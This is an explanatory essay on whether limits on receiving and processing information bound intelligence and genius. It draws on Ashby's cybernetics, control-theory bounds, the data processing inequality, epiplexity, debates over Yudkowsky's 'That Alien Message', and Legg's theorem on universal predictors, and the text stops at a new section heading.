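# Does information throughput limit intelligence, and is genius more than processing data?

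## What does it mean to say that intelligence is limited by information?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in 1961 that the intelligence of both people and machines "cannot exceed their powers of receiving and processing information". He made the claim in the abstract of *What is an intelligent machine?*, a paper he gave at a computer conference in Los Angeles that May. Within that limit, Ashby wrote, engineers could make machines as intelligent as they pleased.

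Ashby (1903–1972) spent most of his working life in English psychiatric hospitals, and at first he treated his theories about the brain as a private hobby. He became a pioneer of cybernetics, which the British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016) defines as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1948 he built the homeostat, an electrical device of four linked units that changed its settings at random until it settled back into balance. The University of Illinois Archives list him among the founders of the Ratio Club, a group of researchers interested in cybernetics that included Alan Turing. They also describe two of his books, *Design for a Brain* (1952) and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), as influential. By the time of the Los Angeles paper, he had moved to Illinois to teach biophysics and electrical engineering.

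Ashby used the word "intelligence" in a narrow sense. He counted only goal-seeking processes as intelligent, and he said a person or a computer shows intelligence by "appropriate selection", which means picking the right option from a set of possible ones. He argued that information limits intelligence because nothing can pick correctly more often than chance unless it has received and processed some information about which option is right.

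### Three claims in one sentence

Ashby's sentence sets separate limits on receiving information and processing it. An *intake limit* depends on how much relevant data reaches the system. A doctor may miss malaria if the patient never mentions a trip to the tropics, and a cleverer doctor with the same notes may miss it too. A *processing limit* depends on how much computation the system can do on the data it has. In chess, both players see the whole board, so the loser has all the data but fails to work out enough from it.

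The discovery of Neptune in 1846 shows that processing existing data can sometimes replace gathering more. Astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. They could have searched for the cause by sweeping the sky with a telescope. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams instead used the existing data to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be. According to *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), pencil and paper did in a few months what a telescopic search might have taken a lifetime to do. The calculation was possible only because the old records of Uranus already contained traces of the new planet, and an observer still had to point a telescope at the predicted spot to confirm it.

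At about the same time as Ashby's paper, Bremermann (1962) conjectured a physical version of the processing limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*. He proposed that quantum theory sets a maximum rate of data processing for every system, man-made or biological, though practical computers did not reach it.

The remaining claim is that a genius differs from a large data-processing system only in degree. Both take in information and select, but the genius does more of this or does it better. Ashby's editor certainly thought the argument applied to genius. In *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of Ashby's writings, Conant (1981) reprinted the Los Angeles paper under the heading "Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius". The introduction to that group of papers, just before Ashby's 1956 article, sums up the argument by remarking that even a so-called genius cannot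 escape the laws of information.

That remark is weaker than the claim that genius is only processing of a high degree. Fuel limits how far a car can travel, but two cars with the same tank can differ in many other ways. Similarly, Ashby's bound could hold for every genius even if something other than the volume of processing set them apart from everyone else. Someone can therefore accept both limits and still reject the claim about degree. To derive that claim from the bound, one would also have to show that nothing else makes the difference.

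### Units of information, and the difference between speed and delay

A *bit* is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a tossed coin came down heads. Selecting one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Ashby gave the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then has to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Both select the same plumber, but the amount of selection depends on how many alternatives each had to rule out.

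Plenty of bits can reach a system without telling it anything it needs. A camera pointed at a blank wall may send millions of them every second, and none will bear on tomorrow's weather. *Mutual information* measures the part that counts: how many bits one quantity tells you about another. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, before anyone looks at Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose that it rains on half of all days and that a neighbour carries an umbrella on exactly those days. A glimpse of the neighbour is then worth one full bit about the rain. If the neighbour carries the umbrella every day, rain or shine, the glimpse is worth nothing. If the neighbour judges correctly on nine days in ten, wet or dry, it is worth about 0.53 of a bit. The word "relevant" in the intake limit refers to this quantity,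 and a count of the raw data arriving can overstate it enormously.

*Throughput* is the amount of information a system takes in or processes per unit of time. *Latency* is the delay before a signal or result arrives. People often call both of them "speed", but a system can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. A lorry carrying 10,000 disks of 20 terabytes each on a ten-hour drive delivers about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ bits in 36,000 seconds, or some 44 trillion bits per second. An ordinary digital telephone line carries 64,000 bits per second, so the lorry has roughly 700 million times its throughput. But the first bit on the lorry arrives after ten hours, while the first word on the telephone arrives in a fraction of a second. The lorry is therefore good for moving an archive but useless for a conversation, which needs low latency.

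*Serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Dough has to rise before it is baked, however many bakers there are. Ten ovens can bake ten times as many loaves a day as one, which increases throughput, but the first loaf takes just as long. Extra workers likewise do little to speed up a problem with great serial depth. Solving it much sooner requires faster steps or a method that needs fewer of them.

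*Memory* is information that a system keeps for later use. Storing information and retrieving it are separate abilities. For example, a library that has lost its catalogue still holds every book, but it is of little use to someone who needs a particular page quickly.

### Understanding, genius and superintelligence

These quantities have agreed definitions. The words for what they are supposed to explain do not.

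*Understanding* here means grasping how things depend on one another, so that one can explain, predict and answer what-if questions. A harbourmaster can predict high water from a tide table, but someone who understands tides can also say how they would change if the Moon were twice as massive. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is just the ability to give such answers or also requires something more, such as a conscious grasp of the subject. If it requires more, a system could answer every such question correctly without understanding anything.

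*Genius* means the capacity for rare, original and valuable intellectual achievement, whatever explains it. Defining it by processing power or a special gift would settle in advance whether genius is more than processing data. Some writers use the word for an ability that a person has whether or not anyone notices, while others use it for achievements that later generations have judged great.

Ashby thought that people admire the wrong part of original work. He wrote that new ideas are easy to produce, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will generate them in profusion, and that what is remarkable in a genius is the discrimination that winnows them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, describes intelligence as two abilities, a creative one that draws appropriate distinctions and a second that chooses well among the things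 distinguished. It notes that Ashby attended largely to the second. This is a real gap in his account, because selection needs a set to select from. If the rarest achievement of a great scientist is to see that a certain set of possibilities exists at all, a measure of how well someone picks from a given set will miss it. Ashby would presumably reply that arriving at the new set is itself a selection from some larger set of ways to describe the problem. That may be right, but it doesn't explain where the larger set comes from.

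*Superintelligence* means a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The worry behind the definition was older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, includes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and remarks Good made in 1959.

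Good's definition compares only results, so a machine could meet it by running very fast, combining many processors or thinking in some better way. An intelligence explosion would not break Ashby's bound, because each machine in the series could receive and process more information than the one before, which would raise its limit.

### Whether hardware and data are enough

Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This guess makes most sense if genius is ordinary thought on a larger scale. He found some support for that view in chess, where many ideas that demand imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world another writer had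 put at 100,000 million pounds or more, but he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

Good was less sure what the money should buy. He expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than the brain. But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons (later counts are higher), all able to work at once, so he concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of elements active together. He also thought that a machine with reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations than the brain, which may spend much of its activity guarding against the errors of unreliable neurons. He considered storage the easy part of memory. He estimated that a person can learn no more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the 1960s could hold that many without much difficulty. He found human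 recall close to magical, and he held that the greatest mental achievements depend on more than memory of any kind.

A calculation by Ashby illustrates why a better method can matter more than raw speed. In his example, the answer to a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. A machine that tests every combination, one per second, will need a number of years almost two thousand digits long. Increasing its speed to a million tests per microsecond removes only about twelve of those digits. If a machine can instead settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one per second. Both machines process information, but no plausible improvement in hardware would let the first catch up with the second. Not every problem can be divided into components that can be settled separately, and someone or something has to find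 out whether a given problem can.

Whether more hardware or more data helps therefore depends on which of Ashby's limits binds. If the available data do not contain the answer, a faster computer will only exhaust them sooner, and progress requires new instruments or experiments. If the data already contain the answer, as the records of Uranus contained Neptune's position, more computation may find it without another observation. Whether hardware and data together would be enough to surpass the best human thinkers depends on whether genius is more than processing data. If it is, a builder could supply unlimited amounts of both and still get a machine that only did ordinary intellectual work extremely well.

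## Why did Ashby think information limits genius and machines alike?

In 1956 Ashby described problem-solving as selection, and in 1961 he added that information limits this selection. If that limit holds for every orderly system, it applies to a genius as much as to a computer.

### Ideas are cheap and selection is not

In the 1956 article, Ashby took his standard of intelligence from ordinary intelligence tests. In one, an examiner shows a child a model car, a dog and a shoe in a row, hides them, covers the dog and shows the row again. The child passes if she names the dog out of all the words she could have said. In his 1961 paper for the Western Joint Computer Conference, Ashby judged adults the same way. A chess player shows his powers by picking the few legal moves that bring him quickly nearer to a win, whatever he says about himself. Signalmen show theirs by choosing settings that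 prevent accidents through long spells of heavy traffic.

In Ashby's view, producing possible answers takes no intelligence. A doodling child may happen to write cos²x + sin²x = 1. If each of the line's 13 symbols could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, possible lines of that length, so picking out this one is a 73-bit selection. Ashby calculated that if a molecule's left and right turns after each collision are read as a string of binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. This doesn't show that the air knows trigonometry, because it spells out false equations just as readily. The doodling child does too, but becomes, in Ashby's words, "not more but less productive" after some training in mathematics.

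This is why Ashby admired how a genius selects ideas, rather than the flow of ideas. The example of the air works only for short answers, though. Selecting a particular page of 3,000 symbols takes about 17,000 bits, and all the air on Earth would not spell out that page by chance in the age of the universe. Finding a page-long proof therefore requires a source of ideas that already favours sensible ones. Ashby could reply that part of the selecting was done when that source was formed, and that this also required information. His limit would still hold, but a genius might then owe more to the quality of the ideas that occur to her than to how she selects among them later.

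### Selecting better than chance

In the 1961 paper, Ashby took as a postulate that selecting better than chance requires information, and he defended it by describing what could happen if it were false. An exam candidate could start writing the right answer before the examiner had set the question. A householder could submit an accurate claim for fire damage before the fire broke out, and a computer could begin to print its answer before anyone had run the program tape. Ashby called such feats magic, and he invited anyone who exempted the human brain from the postulate to produce evidence of such a feat.

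Ashby's postulate concerns average performance. Someone who picks numbers at random from a directory of 50,000 will find the right plumber once in 50,000 tries, without any information. A single brilliant success therefore cannot refute the postulate, since it may have been luck. But a scientist who is repeatedly right against long odds must have had information from somewhere.

In each of Ashby's absurd cases, someone succeeds without having the data. People who believe in genius usually claim instead that a genius sees in the data what others miss. Ashby's argument rules out success without the data, but his postulate allows this kind of insight.

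Ashby quantified the postulate with a theorem from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon's tenth theorem concerns a noisy line with a second channel that carries corrections. To remove a certain amount of error, the correction channel has to carry at least that much information. Ashby admitted that the theorem had a somewhat different aim, but he treated anyone who keeps things on course as a correction channel. A workshop manager whose day keeps going wrong has to take in at least as much information as the disorder he removes, and pass it on in his instructions.

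This reasoning supports the intake limit better than the processing limit. Shannon's measure does not count the effort of working something out. By that measure, a chess player who knows the rules and sees the board has no uncertainty left, even if she cannot find the best move. Ashby said that a mind must process information as well as receive it, but he had shown only that the information must pass through the mind. A limit on computation needs a separate argument, based on time and physical resources.

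### How many bits a search needs

The size of a selection sets a minimum on the number of yes-or-no answers a searcher has to collect. In Ashby's problem, a thousand components with a hundred possible values each give 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. Finding the right one takes about 6,644 bits of information.

| Way of searching | Tests needed at most | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
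| Try every combination | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years |
| Settle each component separately | 100,000 | about 28 hours |
| Halve the remaining options each time | about 6,644 | about 1 hour 51 minutes |

Ashby derived the lower bound by imagining an agent who picks one object out of N while a helper calls "accept" or "reject". A call carries the most information when both words are equally likely, which happens if each call can halve the remaining objects. The agent then needs about log₂ N calls, the number of binary digits in the written answer.

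Every search method must take in the same 6,644 bits, but methods differ in how much information each test provides. When 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations remain, a "reject" is almost certain, so it removes almost no uncertainty. The first test of a single component has a 1-in-100 chance of success and provides about 0.08 of a bit, while a question that halves the possibilities provides a whole bit. Extra speed does little for a blind search because each answer provides almost no information.

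Not every problem allows the better questions. A burglar who tries a wrong combination on a good safe learns only that the whole combination is wrong. Ashby nevertheless expected most real problems to fall far below the upper bound, because the world has structure. Four separate chair legs have 24 degrees of freedom, but joined in a chair they have only six. An aircraft's strength and lightness mostly change smoothly with its shape, so a designer can work towards the best design without trying them all. Past experience also helps. In one of Ashby's puzzles, a searcher who knows that the solutions lie in certain quarters of a board needs about 2.4 trials on average, while one who searches at random when the solutions are scattered needs about 3.6. But knowledge of structure is itself information, which the searcher must have acquired somehow.

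One of Ashby's estimates shows how misleading an upper bound can be. He supposed that White and Black each have ten men, with six squares open to each man, and asked how long it would take to examine the next two moves on both sides. At a million possibilities a second, he got nearly a billion billion years. That figure is right only if all ten men on a side move at once. In real chess, only one man moves per turn, so there are 60⁴, or about 13 million, lines of play. The same machine could examine them in 13 seconds.

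### Requisite variety and feedback

A pilot or a thermostat has to keep selecting responses as new disturbances arrive. Ashby addressed this case with the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook on his work, describes the law as "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences.

Imagine a dial with 16 positions. A gust can knock it to any of them, and an operator may turn it on by 0, 4, 8 or 12 places. She can always bring it back to one of the four positions from 0 to 3, but she cannot narrow the result any further. As long as no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, the rule is

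number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses,

which here gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4. In bits, the disturbances amount to 4, her responses can absorb 2, and 2 remain. To hold the dial at a single position she needs 16 responses, and she needs to see where the gust has left it. The condition about responses matters. If the dial had a spring that pulled it back to zero from anywhere, it would need no operator.

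Some four decades later, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a theorem that covers both the operator and the spring. They measured control by how far it reduces entropy, which is the uncertainty H of the previous section applied to the state of the system:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy reduction a controller achieves with feedback. ΔH(open) is the most it could achieve without feedback, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C. Each bit the controller gathers about the system can therefore add at most one bit to the reduction possible without feedback.

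Their simplest example amounts to a coin under a cup, which the controller may either leave alone or turn over. If heads and tails are equally likely, a controller that can't see the coin can't make it more predictable. One that sees the coin can turn it over whenever it shows tails, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its observation is right only 90 per cent of the time, it can get heads 90 per cent of the time. This removes 0.53 of a bit, equal to the information the observation provides. If the controller could instead set the coin to heads regardless of what it showed, it wouldn't need to see it. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds that the blind term must be the best that blind control could do from any starting distribution, not only from the actual one.

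In chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow at every step, the theorem sets a minimum rate at which a controller must gather information. Touchette and Lloyd considered a controller whose every available action, on its own, lets the uncertainty grow. If that uncertainty at least doubles at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the system from spreading out, however cleverly it chooses its actions.

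*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that the theorem covers a single step of control. Over many steps, adding up the measurements would exaggerate what they can achieve. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that only new information reduces the entropy further, so a controller gains nothing from measurements that repeat information it already has.

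John Wentworth and David Lorell have raised the related question of how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. The answer depends on how one counts. Suppose a safe has 100 switches, a locksmith knows it has one of two equally likely codes, and a lamp on the door shows which. She gets one try. The lamp doubles her chance of opening the safe, from 50% to 100%. No yes-or-no observation can more than double the best chance of hitting a fixed target without it.

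She arrived with 99 bits of information, having already narrowed 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes to two. A random setting of the switches would open the safe only once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, so one could credit her with 100 bits of optimization when the door opens and none when it stays shut. On that count she averages 50 bits without the lamp and 100 with it. The lamp's single bit of observation seems to add 50 because she already had the other 99.

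### How a machine can exceed its designer

Ashby wanted machines that could solve problems their builders could not, and he imagined amplifiers that would give their users an I.Q. of a million. He rejected the familiar objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, comparing it to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could deliver more work than the man driving it put in. A stoker shovelling coal can turn all the wheels of a factory without breaking the conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the larger energy of the coal.

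Selection can work in the same two stages. A gardener chooses only the sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. The man who needed a plumber likewise made a one-bit choice that set off his secretary's much larger selection. The extra bits came from the directory, which someone had to compile.

Ashby's homeostat, a machine of four linked units, found working combinations without a directory. He designed it to rest only when all four of its needles were stable at the centre. Until then it kept changing its internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 combinations he had taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby specified the goal but did not know which combinations would meet it. The machine had to try them, and each trial provided a little information about what worked.

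In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, a 1952 paper also in Conant's collection, Ashby argued that it can. If the machine can use information from its own experience, it can come to show more design than its designer put in. In his view, its real designer is both its builder and the environment it has since learned from. The machine can therefore exceed its designer without violating the bound, because the bound applies to all the information the machine has received, not only to what its designer knew.

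All of this requires a reliable test of success. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, a blog post about the 1956 article, concludes that everything depends on how efficiently a system can tell good from bad, and suggests that the AI industry is now rediscovering this. Ashby's example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Anyone with the statistics could check whether a country met those conditions, but each trial on a real population might take years. He proposed searching in models instead, as Le Verrier and Adams did for Neptune. This finds good answers only if the model resembles the real economy, and building such a model takes a lot of information.

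### What evolution and schooling supply

Ashby's measure of the information a person uses to solve a problem includes what she already knew. If it counted only what she took in while working, people would exceed his limit every day. He raised this point himself in 1961 and used it to support his argument. A mathematician who quickly solves a problem in solid geometry draws on a childhood of moving her arms and legs through three-dimensional space, the Euclid she learned at school and a brain that evolution shaped in such a space, though she may think she has used very little information. Ashby proposed to measure this prior information by the amount of programming a computer would need to reach the same answer by the same process. Similarly, a teacher can explain the rows and diagonals of a chessboard to a ten-year-old with a flick of the finger because the boy already knows what a line is.

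Under this reply, the bound still holds, but it limits what a mind can do with all the information it has ever received, including what its ancestors passed down, rather than just the information arriving at the moment. A slow reader who already knows a lot about a subject can then outperform a fast reader who knows nothing about it.

The reply also makes the bound hard to test, because nobody knows how to measure the inherited part. If someone performed better than their known information intake seemed to allow, Ashby could always credit the difference to preprogramming. But his account does make one testable prediction. He thought people were quick only at problems for which experience or heredity had prepared them, and called the brain "a system of remarkable inflexibility". Their advantage over machines should therefore shrink in tasks that break the regularities of ordinary space, such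 as the rule that nearby things tend to behave alike. Someone who stayed quick and accurate at many such tasks without practice would be evidence against him.

### A limit that most experts may clear

Even counting every source, Ashby's limit may be too loose to distinguish a genius from anyone else. Suppose a physicist writes a twenty-page paper of 60,000 characters. With Ashby's 50 signs, selecting that exact text from all texts of the same length takes about 340,000 bits. By the same count, a student who has read ten textbooks of a million characters each has received about 56 million bits. Most of those bits have no bearing on the new result, and nobody has a good way to measure the part that does. But if the published literature held enough information for the physicist to write the paper, Ashby's limit would have allowed any colleague who had read the same things to write it too.

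Ashby also considered efficiency. At the Western Joint Computer Conference, he defined an intelligent machine as one that processes information "with high efficiency" to achieve a great deal of appropriate selection. The bound does not account for efficiency, but *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines it exactly for feedback. A controller is optimal if its gain over blind control equals the information its sensor gathers, and a poorer controller wastes some of that information.

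If minds differ in this way, two people can read the same books and one can come much closer than the other to learning all that the books allow. A thinker who sees that a thousand-part problem splits into separate parts will learn more from each test than a faster thinker who doesn't see this, though Ashby's bound is the same for both.

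## How much can be learned from little data?

However well someone reads, she cannot learn more about the world from a set of books than the books convey. A theorem called the *data processing inequality* makes this exact. If someone computes Z from Y alone, Z cannot tell you more about X than Y does:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

In the earlier example, the neighbour's umbrella matches the weather on nine days in ten. If a lodger in a windowless basement hears each morning whether the neighbour has the umbrella, she can get at most 0.53 of a bit about that day's rain, however she analyses the news. If the news is itself wrong on one day in ten, she can get at most 0.32 of a bit. These limits apply only while the umbrella is her sole source, so she can do better if she also hears thunder, which gives her new data.

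The inequality describes averages over many possible cases. For a single object, such as one book, mathematicians use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that no deterministic procedure can raise the information one object has about another by more than a constant. Adding random guesses helps only with negligible probability.

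### Can an AI know more than its data?

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to doubt the common conclusion that an AI trained on human writing can never surpass the humans who wrote it.

The inference is right about facts that left no trace. If a letter burned in 1700 and nothing that survives depends on its contents, no model will recover them. But the inequality compares a model's output with everything in its data, not with what any of the writers understood. Observers can record information without realizing it, as the old records of Uranus show. A model could therefore stay within the limit and still produce findings that are new to all of the writers.

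Predicting a text can also require abilities that writing it did not. Finzi and colleagues use an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name before the detective announces it has to work it out from the clues. A model that learns to predict detective stories therefore gets practice in solving crimes from clues.

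The inference also assumes that the data are fixed, whereas an AI that runs an experiment receives information its training text lacked. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, contrast this with a closed loop in which each model learns only from the output of the one before. A model in such a loop gains nothing if it copies its predecessor perfectly, and drifts without correction if it doesn't. In their simplest model of an open loop, a given share of outside data removes the same share of the remaining error. If that share is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 generations, although the last generation got only 1% of its data from outside. If the share instead starts at 1/2 and halves each generation, about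 29% of the original error never goes away.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a harder case. It became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the outcome of every line of play, yet the trained network takes up megabytes. By both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion is clearly wrong, and they seem to be right.

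### Having information and being able to use it

Neither measure counts the work of computing. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes and completely determines them. They are 83 and 97, and anyone can find them with some patient division. For a product of 600 digits, trying every candidate could take about 10³⁰⁰ divisions, and no published method lets an ordinary computer finish in a practical time. Someone who has the product, like a chess player looking at the board, has all the information needed for the answer but still has to work it out.

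Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Here V is the set of prediction methods the observer can use. H_V(Y) is her uncertainty about Y, in bits, when she uses the best of those methods without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is her uncertainty when she can see X. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

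Their main example is a message encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Suppose the message states whether a fleet will sail, and both answers are equally likely. With unlimited computing power, an interceptor could get one bit from it. If she cannot break the code, no method in V predicts the answer better with the message than without it, so its usable information is about zero. Once someone decrypts it for her, the usable information rises to one bit. The mutual information does not rise, so the data processing inequality, which applies to mutual information, still holds.

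Applying this measure to genius would require specifying the methods a person can use. Researchers can do this for a particular type of computer model, but nobody can do it for a physicist.

Physicists have nevertheless taken up the general idea. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some quantum states look incompressible to an observer with limited computing power, though an observer with unlimited power would find almost no uncertainty in them. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in fundamental physics, adds that the order in which a limited learner sees the data can change what it learns.

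Finzi and colleagues tried to separate what a limited observer can learn from a data set from what will only look like noise. They consider all the programs that can predict the data within a given computing time, and pick the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + bits needed to specify the data once you have the program.

The length of that program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the paper's term for learnable structure. The remaining bits count as noise for an observer with that much computing time.

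The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict from the starting row how the row would look after 48 updates. Under rule 15 there was little to learn, and the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result looked random to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computation and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with enough computing power could just apply them. A weaker observer has to learn about the moving patterns that rule 54 produces and what happens when they collide. The paper explains AlphaZero in the same way, since a page of rules can contain a great deal for a learner with limited computing power to discover.

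In another test, which used rule 30, the researchers hid some of the starting cells. The computation a model needed to reach its best predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every way of filling them in. There are about a thousand ways to fill in ten hidden cells and about a billion ways to fill in thirty.

The order of the data also mattered. Models learned more structure from records of chess games when the final position came before the moves than when it came after, although both orders contain the same Shannon information. These models were also later more accurate at evaluating which side was ahead. However, the team's two estimates of epiplexity often differ severalfold, and a high value does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

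### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, uses a story to argue about how much a mind with vast computing power could learn from very little data. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, and over about seven weeks they transmit 4,194,304 bits, which seem to be a picture of another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, the physicists know almost exactly what to expect.

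Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity after watching an apple fall for only three frames. A single frame might be enough, if it showed how a blade of grass bends. He adds that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, and that Newton's theory might rank above it.

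He accepts that a finite amount of data limits how much can be learned, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he puts that limit far above anything people achieve. His standard is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight and updates on the data. It would require infinite computing power.

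Some arithmetic supports him. Under such a method, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and roughly 1,000 bits of evidence that distinguish it from its rivals can make it the leading theory. A single uncompressed frame from a 640 × 480 webcam has about 7.4 million bits. If even a small part of them were relevant to the laws of physics, a few frames would be plenty.

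titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a PhD in computational physics, doubts that they do. Three frames might show that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions and that it accelerates. They would not show that masses attract each other. Two apples on the screen fall side by side, not towards each other. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. (The post makes the resulting acceleration ten times too small, but the correct figure still moves each apple only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds.) The same frames would fit a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or a floor that pulls on everything. To measure the attraction between objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance and a cage to keep out the draughts.

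titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without any law of gravitation. Anyone who had confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong. This tells strongly against a confident deduction, but Yudkowsky claimed less than that, because a hypothesis can be under consideration without being likely. How high general relativity would rank also depends on how one measures simplicity. Its equations are short for someone who already has the mathematics of curved space, and long for someone who has to define it first.

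In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another pseudonymous reply, a computer scientist grants for the sake of argument that the frames contain enough information, but denies that a superintelligence could extract it. No intelligence can work out the sex of a third sibling from being told that the first is male and the second female, because the data do not contain it. A map does contain enough information to determine the shortest round trip through a list of cities, but twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and trying them all soon becomes impractical as the list grows. The writer thinks that discovering gravity must also take many steps, each building on earlier ones. A system can skip steps only if it already has the knowledge they would have supplied, from training or design.

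The analogy is limited, as the writer partly admits. Nobody has shown that finding a theory of gravity is hard in this sense. Programs have also found the exact shortest route through some maps of tens of thousands of cities by exploiting the map's structure instead of trying every route. One commenter objected that AlphaZero could rediscover centuries of chess theory in an afternoon. The writer answered a similar point by saying that playing several million games is a lot of processing. That is fair, but the writer thereby concedes that a process with a great many steps can finish very quickly.

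These replies weaken Yudkowsky's example more than his general point. A few thousand relevant bits may be enough to favour a simple theory over its rivals, and people probably need far more data than that. But evidence can favour a theory only if the theory is among the hypotheses, and the system must be able to find it with the computation available. Einstein could consider curved spacetime partly because Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry decades earlier.

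### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Perhaps a short program could start with no knowledge at all and still learn any regularity it met. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that this is impossible. He considered programs that read an endless string of 0s and 1s and keep guessing the next digit. A program learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), showed that if a program p can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n, then

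K(p) ≥ n − c,

where K(p) is the complexity of the program and c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

The proof starts with any predictor and builds a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program is slightly longer than the predictor, since it adds only an instruction to flip the answer. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. To learn all sequences of up to n bits of complexity, a program needs about n bits of its own. Legg also proved that slightly more than n bits are enough.

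The theorem holds even with unlimited data and computing time, and a predictor cannot gain the complexity it lacks by observing the sequence. Simple programs can still learn some complex sequences. For example, if a sequence has a million random digits followed by endless zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will eventually predict it correctly. One short program can also learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, at least once n is large. It runs all short programs for long enough and follows one that fits the digits seen so far. This covers every sequence anyone could compute in practice, so a predictor can do without built-in knowledge if it has an impractically large amount of computing time. If complexity includes computing time, a similar bound applies.

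For people, the bound is very loose. A human genome has about six billion bits if one simply counts its letters, and a genius's genome is no longer than anyone else's. The theorem rules out a superintelligence that starts with nothing and can learn everything, but it allows one that starts with a large store of knowledge. Legg also showed that above a complexity he put at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians can never prove that a particular program is this powerful, so anyone who built one would have to judge it by experiment.

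### How chaos limits forecasts

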